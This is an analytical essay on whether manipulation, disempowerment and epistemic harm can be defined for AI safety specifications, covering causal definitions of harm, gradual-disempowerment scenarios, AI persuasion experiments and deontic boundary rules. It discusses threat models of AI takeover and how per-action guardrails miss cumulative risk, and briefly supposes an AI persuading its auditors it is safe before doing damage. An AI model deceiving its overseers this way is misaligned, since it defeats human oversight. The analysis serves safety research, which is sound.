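# Manipulation, disempowerment and epistemic harm: can they be defined without a full model of human values?

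## What a definition of harm has to be told

Manipulation, disempowerment and epistemic harm are three kinds of damage that one party can do to another without touching anyone's body or property. AI safety researchers study them because AI systems advise people, make decisions for them and select what they read. Manipulation influences what a person believes, prefers or does by bypassing their reasoning, though philosophers disagree about what counts as bypassing it. A salesman manipulates a customer if he notices that the customer is lonely and flatters him into buying a warranty he has no use for. Disempowerment is when a person or group loses the ability to steer what happens to them. A widower is disempowered if he lets his son run his bank accounts and ten years later can neither check a payment nor stop one. Whole societies might also lose this ability as AI replaces people in their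 institutions, which is called gradual disempowerment. Epistemic harm is damage to what people believe or to their means of finding things out. Someone whose news feed reports every burglary in the city and little else comes to think his own street is dangerous, even though each report is true.

Manipulation, disempowerment and epistemic harm all bear on autonomy, which Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides into authenticity and agency. People have authenticity when the beliefs, values and reasons they act on are their own and not the product of manipulative or distorting influence. They have agency when they can act on those beliefs, values and reasons and have meaningful options. Prunkl places manipulation and deception under authenticity. Under agency, she includes the loss of competence that may follow when people routinely hand their decisions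 to AI systems. She adds that assessing authenticity requires first deciding which outside influences are permissible, and assessing agency requires first deciding which options and freedoms are essential.

That is awkward for some proposals for safe AI, which rest on the hope that "do no harm" takes far less knowledge of human values than "do good". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. A specification at the top would encode everything that people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties sit much lower, and an engineer needs no theory of the good life to write a rule that a DNA synthesiser must never make certain pathogens. A definition of harm is value-light if it can identify harm from little information about what people care about. Manipulation, disempowerment and epistemic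 harm test whether value-light definitions can go beyond pathogens and collisions, because from outside manipulation can look like explanation, disempowerment like delegation, and epistemic harm like learning. The widower's son at his laptop would look the same if his father had asked for the help and could take the accounts back tomorrow.

Suppose Ana owns a house and has no plan to leave it. An adviser, human or artificial, talks to her, and she sells. In one version, the adviser falsely tells her that the city will soon run a motorway past her door. In a second, the adviser says only true things, such as the age of the roof and the rising taxes, but leaves out every reason to stay. In a third, the adviser explains her whole situation well, and as they talk Ana realises that she would rather live near her daughter. In all three versions, she signs the same contract with the same buyer at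 the same price.

### Two definitions built on causal models

The most developed formal definitions of harm use causal models. A causal model is a list of variables and a set of equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. Factors outside the model determine the remaining variables, which are called "exogenous". To work out what would have happened if one variable had been different, the modeller replaces that variable's equation with a chosen value, keeps the other equations the same and recalculates. In Ana's case, one variable might stand for what the adviser says, another for what Ana believes, and a third for whether she sells the house. If the modeller sets the first variable to "nothing", the recalculated result is that Ana keeps the house.

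Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add three things to such a model: a variable for the outcome, a utility function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and a default utility, which is the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harmful. An event then harms a person if two conditions hold:

- the actual outcome is worth less than the default utility;
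- the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here means more than "would not have happened otherwise". Suppose that a rival adviser was waiting outside with the same lie, so that Ana would have sold in any case. On the simple reading the first adviser's lie made no difference and therefore did no harm. The definition avoids this by letting the modeller hold some variables at their actual values while changing the event. The rival in fact said nothing. Hold that fixed, take away the first adviser's lie, and Ana keeps her house, so the lie was a cause. (A stricter version of the definition also asks that the alternative would not really have left her worse off; the authors expect the two versions to differ rarely.)

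The default utility separates harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. Without it, every withheld gift would count as harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, so it is natural to set the default at receiving one, which means the diner harms the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the default is lower and the diner does no harm. The causal structure is the same in both countries, and the utilities can be too.

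Dalrymple and colleagues took up this definition two years later. Their framework for guaranteed safe AI has a world model, which predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification, which sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks the system against both. In an appendix, they call the causal definition of harm "an appealing starting point" for the specification. Halpern co-wrote both papers. They acknowledge that it is only a start, and that covering people's utilities and the later consequences of an event in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

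Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, had reached a different definition a little earlier. Theirs has no default level of well-being. It has a default action, such as giving a placebo or leaving an investment alone, and it measures harm by how much better off the person would have been had the agent taken that action:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

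Their leading example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, yet doctors prefer treatment 1, and the definition gives a reason. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have survived untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients. Treatment 1 causes no such deaths.

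In that paper, Richens and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm, and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Both quantities come from a single utility function, so anyone with enough information to compute harm in this sense for every action can also compute benefit. The definition on its own therefore doesn't make harm easier to specify than benefit. It does let a designer weigh harm more heavily than benefit, which is useful for other reasons.

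### The sale in numbers

Let Ana's default utility be 0.6 and the value to her of keeping the house be 0.7. Selling is worth 0.4 to her after a lie or a selective account, because her reasons for giving up a home she wanted do not hold up. After the good explanation, selling is worth 0.8.

The causal half of the definition is met in all three versions, because what the adviser said, rather than silence, caused Ana to sell rather than stay. The other half compares numbers. After the lie, Ana is at 0.4, below both the default of 0.6 and the 0.7 she would otherwise have had, so the adviser harmed her. The selective account gives the same result. After the explanation, she is at 0.8, which is above the default, so the adviser did not harm her.

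*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the amount of harm as the lower of the default utility and the utility of the alternative outcome, minus the utility of the actual outcome. Negative results count as zero. Here the harm is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, with silence as the default action, it is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

| What the adviser does | What Ana does | Worth to Ana | Harm with default utility 0.6 | Harm with silence as default action |
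|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Keeps the house | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Lies | Sells | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Selects true facts | Sells | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Explains well | Sells | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Since the physical event does not vary, only the utility function changes the verdict from harm to no harm. Neither definition depends on how the adviser got Ana to sign. If the lie had happened to send her to her daughter's town, and she had flourished there at 0.8, it would count as harmless under both definitions. Both measure outcome harm, the damage that an influence leads to. Process harm, the wrong in how someone was influenced, needs a separate definition.

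### Four value inputs

The numbers above were made up, and a real adviser would need a source for them. A value input is information about interests that is needed to reach a verdict with a definition. The four kinds of value input specify whom to protect, which variables to protect, which baseline to compare with, and how to rank outcomes.

**Whom to protect.** The example counts only Ana, but her daughter may gain from the sale, and a lodger in the basement may lose his home. Beckers and colleagues usually use the utility function of the person affected, but they allow exceptions. To judge whether a parent harms a child by refusing ice cream, they would allow the parent's ranking to replace the child's. Once several people count, their harms have to be combined, and a simple sum ignores how the harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm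 to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One picks its victims at random, and the other takes them all from a poor minority. The sums are equal, but few people would call the policies equally harmful. Expected harm is also equal for a policy certain to harm one named person and a policy that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm, though few people would call those equally harmful either.

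**Which variables to protect.** If the outcome variable in Ana's model had only the values "sold" and "kept", selling would have a single utility, and no choice of utilities could distinguish the lie from the explanation. The table can distinguish them because its outcome also includes what Ana understands and wants. The modeller decided that these things matter before assigning any utilities. Beckers and colleagues illustrate the effect of such decisions with an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. In a model where Betty can only drown or live, the rescue does no harm. If the model also includes a possible rescue that leaves the arm whole, Veronica may have harmed her, depending on the default. Beckers and colleagues do not expect there to be one correct model.

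**Which baseline to compare with.** Richens and colleagues compare an outcome with the result of a default action, while Beckers and colleagues compare it with a default utility. Both baselines have problems. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guideline and the patient suffers a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guideline is the default action, the doctor harmed nobody under the first definition, which Beckers and colleagues find plainly wrong. Similarly, if selective accounts are standard practice among advisers and the modeller takes standard practice as the default action, giving Ana a selective account does her no harm. A default utility avoids this problem, but nothing fixes its level. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing one and say that reasonable people can disagree about it. They regard this flexibility as a feature, and it is one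 for a court that wants to see exactly where two parties differ. But for a designer who hoped to avoid contested questions about values, it moves most of them into one number. If Ana's default is raised from 0.6 to 0.75, for example, an adviser who could have explained her situation but kept quiet has now harmed her by 0.05, so choosing the default also decides whether the adviser had a duty to inform her.

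Even in the medical example, the amount of harm depends on the baseline. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment, and conclude that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, where Richens and colleagues found none, and treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% follows if treatment 2 would have saved four in five of the patients who die under treatment 1. But comparing options with one another can produce a circular ranking. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct a case with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, and C less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce such a circle. But expected utility is the same for the two treatments in the medical example, which doctors do distinguish. Comparing every treatment with a single fixed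 default action would also prevent the circle, because each treatment then gets one number, but one would have to defend the choice of default.

**How to rank outcomes.** Ranking outcomes is where a value-light definition has the best chance of avoiding the need for a full model of human values. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, deciding whether there was harm requires checking only whether the actual outcome is worse than the default and whether the alternative is better than the actual outcome, not by how much. Even the amount of harm depends only on utilities below the default, since the formula cuts off everything above it. A designer could therefore use the definition without ranking the outcomes above the default, such as deciding whether music is better than mountaineering. Ranking the outcomes below the default is easy for broken bones, because people mostly agree about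 them.

Ana's case is not easy, because whether selling the same house harms her depends on what she wants, and the conversation changed what she wants. The value of 0.8 for selling reflects her wish to live near her daughter, which she discovered only while talking to the adviser. If the modeller had used the ranking she held that morning, selling might have been worth 0.5, and the good explanation would have harmed her by 0.1. One possible answer comes from Prunkl, who cites the philosopher John Christman's view that a decision is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. She concludes that watching what users do is not enough, and that somebody has to find out whether they endorse it. That would take another conversation with Ana after the sale, and its result would again be information about her values.

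### Defining, recognising and guaranteeing

When people say that one cannot specify such harms "without knowing human values", they may be thinking of defining a harm (stating what would make an event count as manipulation or disempowerment), recognising it in a particular case, or guaranteeing in advance that a system will never cause it. The value inputs above belong to the definition. Much of the difficulty in the other two tasks has other sources, though it is easily mistaken for a difficulty about values.

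Harm is hard to recognize because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Even if everyone accepts the numbers for Ana and silence as the default action, whether the lie harmed her depends on whether she would have kept the house. If there was an even chance that she would have sold anyway, on terms worth the same 0.4, the expected harm drops from 0.3 to 0.15. Estimating that chance requires knowledge of Ana's psychology and the housing market, which agreement about values doesn't provide. Statistics don't settle such questions in general either, since the two treatments have identical survival rates but differ in harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) treats a case close to the adviser's, in which a human expert makes predictions with a machine's help, and harm occurs when the expert gets one wrong but would have been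 right alone. Observational data cannot identify such harm without further assumptions, though under some assumptions they can put bounds on it.

The bounds can be wide. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks how much an outsider who sees only an AI system's behaviour and the results can infer about the harm the system expects its decisions to cause. It assumes that the system predicts the effects of its decisions correctly. If each of two decisions turns out well for half of the people, the expected harm of taking one rather than the other may be anything from 0 to 0.5. It is 0 if the same half does well under both decisions, and 0.5 if the two halves do not overlap. An inspector with perfect records of an advice system's outcomes would face the same uncertainty, and would need a causal model of how people form decisions to resolve it. Even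 with such a model, deciding whether harm occurred under the definition of Beckers and colleagues is computationally intractable in the general case. Beckers and colleagues reply that practical models will have few variables, which is plausible for a car and a safety fence but much less so for everything Ana believes about her house. Richens and colleagues raise the intractability as an objection to this definition, and note that it does not cover their own example of drug doses, where actions and outcomes vary continuously.

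A safety guarantee, by contrast, can be proved without a general definition of harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design a system that estimates the probability that statements are true and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. A guardrail blocks an answer if giving it, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a harmful event by more than a set threshold. They prove, under assumptions about the training process, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose answers would be dangerous with that guardrail in place. The proof represents the harmful event as a variable, H, which the designer specifies.

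The argument limits which harms H can cover. They must be harms that no one would bring about by chance, because the central premise is that a dangerous predictor must be wrong in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such predictors are rare. A takeover of a power grid may fit that description, but misleading a single homeowner may take only one bad answer. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, as well as deliberate misuse by people. The argument also counts an answer as dangerous only in comparison with giving no answer, so the guardrail would not detect harm that Ana suffered because the system didn't answer.

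Within those limits the proof holds for whatever event the designer writes down, including a poor substitute for the harm he had in mind. "Harm" has disputed borderline cases, so designers look for a proxy that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it. Let H be "the adviser tells Ana something false". That rule requires almost no knowledge of what she cares about, and a verifier might well establish that an adviser never breaks it. But the adviser who mentions only the roof and the taxes complies with the rule, and Ana still ends up at 0.4.

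## Catastrophe without physical harm

After seeing the adviser get round the rule against false statements, a designer might leave such cases to the courts. Misleading Ana wrongs one person, and the law already has ways of dealing with bad advisers. A safety specification for powerful AI systems has to prevent catastrophes, and the designer may believe that every real catastrophe involves death, injury or destruction. If so, the specification needs to name only those three, and manipulation, disempowerment and epistemic harm would matter only when they led to one of them.

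### The case for counting only physical harm

Current practice leans towards physical harm. According to Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, leading AI companies typically test whether their models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or act autonomously in ways that might end in a sudden loss of control. In Chin's scenarios, a biological weapon causes mass casualties, and a sudden loss of control leads to extinction through bioweapons and drones. However, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation.

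The best argument for restricting the definition to physical harm is that it then needs few value inputs. The definition protects everybody, and its variables are people's bodies and the things that keep them alive. Hardly anyone disputes that being alive is better than being dead. A definition that also covers manipulation brings back the disputes about Ana, and governments won't enforce a specification they can't agree on.

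The restriction also seems to exclude few catastrophes. Propaganda that starts a war is a catastrophe because of the war. A guardrail that blocks anything that makes mass death more likely would block that propaganda too, without anyone having to define propaganda. Even stories about a slow loss of control often end in physical harm. In Chin's version, AI displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive.

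Finally, intangible harms look reversible. Someone who believes a lie can learn the truth, and voters who gave away too much power can vote to take it back. If they can't, someone is presumably stopping them, which takes physical force.

To answer this, a critic needs an example of a catastrophe with no physical harm, or one where the physical harm comes too late to serve as a warning.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

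*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) claims to have found both. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. But it puts more weight on these systems' dependence on human labour and thought, which forces them to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

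People earn money by making what other people want, then spend it on what they want themselves. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI might replace human thinking in nearly all tasks, which would leave workers few others to move to. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. Training a person takes years, while a company can copy a trained model for the price of the computing. Students who expect a machine to take over a profession also have less reason to learn it, which would speed up the change. As wages shrank, people's share of spending would shrink too, and producers would cater more to other buyers.

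The last step is the weakest, because profits from AI go to its owners, who are people with human wants. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through ownership or state payments, but argue that the owners' control could become nominal because AI systems would make economic decisions too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. That may happen, but the figures on wages and spending don't establish it. If it doesn't happen, most people would lose influence to a small group of other people, which would be bad but would not mean that humanity had lost control.

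On culture, they draw on the theory of cultural evolution, in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but only through people, and an ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. This limit weakens once AI systems also write, select and pass on ideas. An idea could then spread because machines reproduce it easily. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data. Later models from other companies would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage. It shows the mechanism at work, but one persona is weak evidence of a change in how culture evolves.

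States depend on their people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who apply the law. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages. Automated forces would replace soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems would draft and interpret laws, and politicians would ask those systems which laws to pass. Elections might still continue. The comparison with rentier states is the best evidence for the argument, because such states exist and political scientists have studied them. It supports the direction of the effect but not its size, since even an oil-rich state still needs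 people to run its security forces.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the three systems would correct one another, for instance by the state protecting people whom the economy no longer needs. One system can influence another harmfully as easily as helpfully, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy in one system can also worsen the problem in another. If the state taxes AI and supports everyone from the proceeds, people come to depend on the state while no longer funding it, which gives the state leverage over them. If the state instead polices what AI systems publish, it gains power over what citizens hear. The incentive to replace people is also much the same in all three systems, so they are likely to weaken together.

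In this account, somebody buys a better service at each step, and no AI system has to deceive anyone or disobey an instruction. Yet the account still relies on a value input. Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the degree it gives people what they want, and they acknowledge that culture shapes what people want. If a culture made largely by machines taught people to want very little influence, nothing would have gone wrong by this measure. Ana's case raised the same difficulty, since the conversation changed what she wanted. Kulveit and colleagues answer that one can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare, but then somebody has to decide what welfare includes.

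### Accumulating damage and missing resistance

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route, "accumulative" AI catastrophe, which she contrasts with "decisive" catastrophes that come as one abrupt event. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises her scenario as a convergence of lesser harms: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital, biological and epistemic security, surveillance and the loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. A society could survive any one of these, but together they wear down its ability to absorb shocks, until an event it would once have withstood sets off an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore ends with a triggering event, whereas in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues people can lose their influence without one.

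Jedlička finds both accounts implausibly smooth. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and they do so differently in different places. The European Union, with its stronger worker protections, may absorb job losses that would cause upheaval elsewhere, and China's ruling party can restrict AI in ways that the United States government can't. Diverging paths are therefore more likely than a uniform worldwide slide. Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could alone provoke a social upheaval large enough to redirect or stop its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

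This complaint about probability is reasonable, but slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural resistance, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a restriction grows with the value it gives up, and countries that restrain themselves may fall behind those that don't. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He allows that some paths may end in disempowerment, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government that suppressed the unrest might set a society's course permanently.

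How likely such an outcome is and whether it would be a catastrophe are separate questions. Sienicki and Sienicki address the second in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). They distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, and stress that a healthy and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered. Disempowerment might kill nobody, and a disaster that killed an enormous number of people might leave survivors able to rebuild, so counting deaths can't measure how bad an outcome is for humanity's future.

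They also put the point in terms of probability. Let E be the event that at least one of the three outcomes occurs, and let C be a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation. Then:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The second term covers outcomes that humanity reaches without any such catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an analyst may drop the term only by explicitly assuming it is zero. If C stands for physical catastrophes, a specification that names only physical harms assumes the term is zero.

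They don't estimate the second term, but they set out what someone would have to show to claim that it is large. People would have to be unable to challenge important decisions or revise the arrangements behind them, and they would have to have permanently lost every realistic way of regaining that ability. Heavy reliance on AI or a long period without control would not be enough. In describing their scenario, Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the loss but say much less about why it would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki add that calling the loss existential requires a judgment about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. These are two of the four value inputs, which variables to protect and whom to protect.

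### When the alarm would sound

The usefulness of a monitor that responds only to death, injury and destruction depends on when in a scenario physical harm occurs, if it occurs at all.

**The end state itself, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, is free of physical harm.** People might be richer than they are today, with less crime and better public services. Human culture might flourish at the margins, as many Indigenous cultures in North America produce remarkable art while having little say in the states around them. But nearly all economic activity would serve purposes that no human had chosen. The monitor would never raise an alarm, and most of the statistics that governments watch would be improving.

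Under the causal definition of harm, with the default utility set at today's standard of living, this future harms nobody unless the modeller includes influence among the things that matter. Whether that result is a mistake depends on values. Kulveit and colleagues think that losing the power to direct resources towards chosen ends would be an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell. A reader who cares only about comfort could disagree, but can accept their other reason for concern. They concede that the cultural version of this future isn't obviously bad in itself, but worry that people in it could no longer correct a harmful turn. Such a reader could therefore value influence as insurance against later harm.

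A different alarm would have to track people's influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Other researchers have proposed formal measures of how much a person can change through their actions. All of these can be measured with little knowledge of what people want. However, labour's share could fall by the same amount whether AI extends people's abilities or displaces their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing the two as an open problem.

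**Physical harm comes only at the end of this path.** In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the supply chains for necessities decay because people no longer spend enough to sustain them. The monitor sounds when people start to go without necessities. That might leave some time to respond, because shortages would probably come unevenly, with prices rising before goods disappeared. But the same process also takes away the usual remedies. Hungry people whose labour nobody needs can't threaten to strike, and they may have little money or political influence left. Kasirzadeh's scenario would give even less warning, and society would not recover from it. Chin compares this kind of risk with the "flash crash" of May 2010. The markets had taken years to hand their trading over to fast algorithms, but the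 failure took minutes. American share indices fell and rebounded within half an hour, and the fall briefly erased almost a trillion dollars.

A monitor that checks individual actions can't protect against these catastrophes, even if it forecasts physical harm as the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues does. A defender of physical definitions could argue that if replacing workers eventually leads to famine, a system that forecasts famine will block the replacements. But no single decision in these scenarios raises the risk by more than the guardrail's threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and ten million separate decisions to replace someone with an AI system each raise the probability of famine by one in a hundred million. The guardrail permits every decision, and together they add about ten percentage points. A threshold low enough to catch them would block nearly everything.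 One could instead limit the total risk, but someone would then have to decide how much of it each company may use. This problem comes from checking actions one at a time, and doesn't show that the physical definition is wrong about what the harm is.

**An intangible step prepares a physical one.** An AI system might persuade its auditors that it is safe and do damage once they approve it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) mention this danger in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* when they explain why persuasive AI matters. Chin compares a sudden loss of control to Chile's coup of September 1973, which followed a similar pattern. The officers had coordinated in secret, and the elected president could do little once the military had turned against him. A monitor that responded only to violence would not have raised an alarm until the day of the coup.

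Physical definitions work better here than in the other scenarios, because they cover the eventual harm and a later causal analysis would count the persuasion as one of its causes. But the harm can be identified this way only after the audit that should have prevented it. A designer can reduce this problem with a narrow extra rule, such as allowing an AI system to communicate with its auditors only through fixed test procedures. This rule needs no general theory of manipulation because it specifies whom to protect and from what. It works because auditors, unlike voters, are few and known in advance.

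### Does a permanent loss of control need force?

Defenders of the physical view also argue against the painless end state by claiming that a permanent loss of control always has physical effects. A population that has lost control will sooner or later object to something, and whoever wants to keep things as they are must then restrain the objectors, leaving traces such as arrests, closed roads and broken bones. On this view, anyone who adds imprisonment to the list of physical harms will detect every real case.

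The history Jedlička cites lends this some support. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. He thinks a society is unlikely to become disempowered without attempts at serious revolt.

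But people who object don't always need restraining, because sometimes others can ignore them. A strike doesn't hurt an employer if AI systems can do the work. The same goes for citizens who withhold taxes or military service that the state no longer needs. Restraint becomes necessary only when objectors turn to sabotage or revolt, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let a state predict unrest and prevent it. Jedlička thinks they pass over this step too quickly, and he has a point, since revolutions have surprised states with extensive surveillance before. Still, if the surveillance worked, the state might prevent unrest just by freezing bank accounts or refusing permits, which would leave records but injure nobody.

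A designer can still use the objection by adding coercion to the list of physical harms. This would catch many cases that a count of injuries would miss, and coercion is easier to define than manipulation. But defining it requires value judgments. Police also restrain burglars, so the designer must decide which restraint is legitimate. People disagree about that, but courts have long experience with such disagreements.

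The objection fails for people whom an AI system has persuaded, because nobody needs to restrain someone who agrees. Suppose the citizens of one country, over years of conversation with AI advisers, become convinced that they should hand over their institutions, and freely vote to do so. Citizens of another country reach the same decision because the advisers explained the matter well and the decision was a good one. The physical record would be the same in both countries, as it was in Ana's case. If there is harm in the first country, it lies wholly in the persuasion, so no list of physical harms can include it.

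In a real population, Jedlička expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and defend them politically, while others resent being told what to do and resist. A persuaded majority might then restrain the objectors itself and regard this as ordinary policing. The painless end state therefore requires an AI system to persuade enough people, though not necessarily everyone, and the persuasion must withstand opposing arguments and last.

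### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how persuasive AI systems are comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. They first published the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. A program then assigned them at random to a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. The researchers instructed the AI models to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again.

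They also sought out good human opponents for the AI. Besides ordinary members of the public, they recruited the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

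| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

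The row for coached debaters comes from an analysis of the second experiment alone. In the same kind of analysis of the first experiment, the AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

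The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

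These are large effects for fifteen minutes of text, but they fall far short of what the country in the example would need. The most serious shortfall is in how long they last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In that group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

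The setting also favoured persuasion. Participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation, and nobody argued the other side. The positions concerned ordinary policy, and at most £1 was at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that people in ordinary life give political messages much less attention, and that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. They didn't test persuaders whom participants already knew and trusted. Shifting average opinion by a few points for a few months is very different from persuading a country to give up self-government.

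Each of these effects came from a single short conversation, but hundreds of millions of people now talk with chatbots every week. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, add to it, or provoke resistance. Records of ordinary chatbot use may be better evidence of whether people hand over their judgement in daily life. Even a small, temporary shift could matter, for instance in a close election, and the companies that build the models decide which positions the models will argue for.

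The results bear more directly on the auditors than on the voters. The decay found in the follow-up survey is little reassurance, because an auditor who approves a dangerous system has done the damage even if the doubts return later. Auditors have their own evidence and know their subject, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points rather than 7.0. But nobody in these experiments was auditing anything, and it is unknown whether that difference would be larger for an expert with test results.

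A designer also could not find the harmful conversations by asking people whether someone had misled them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants who heard more false claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as those who heard more true ones.

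## Forbidding boundary crossings

People often can't tell when someone has misled them, so a designer could ignore the effects of a conversation and look only at how an influence enters a person. A bullet, a sedative in the tea and an electrode in the brain all change people while bypassing their eyes and ears, whatever those people value. A rule against such routes might protect everyone from a powerful AI system, including people whose wishes its designers know nothing about.

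### A few features near zero

David Dalrymple (known online as Davidad), the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has pursued this idea. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (Davidad, 2022) proposes the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what is required or forbidden). Each course of events that a world model predicts for an AI system's plan gets a score on several features. Each score is zero if nothing of the forbidden kind happens, and falls further below zero the more of it happens. Davidad conjectures that people could find a set of such features that they understand, that scientifically achievable technology could keep at zero, and that would make existential safety likely as long as every score stayed near zero.

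He compares this to a sound engineer who knows nothing about music but can still protect an audience's hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

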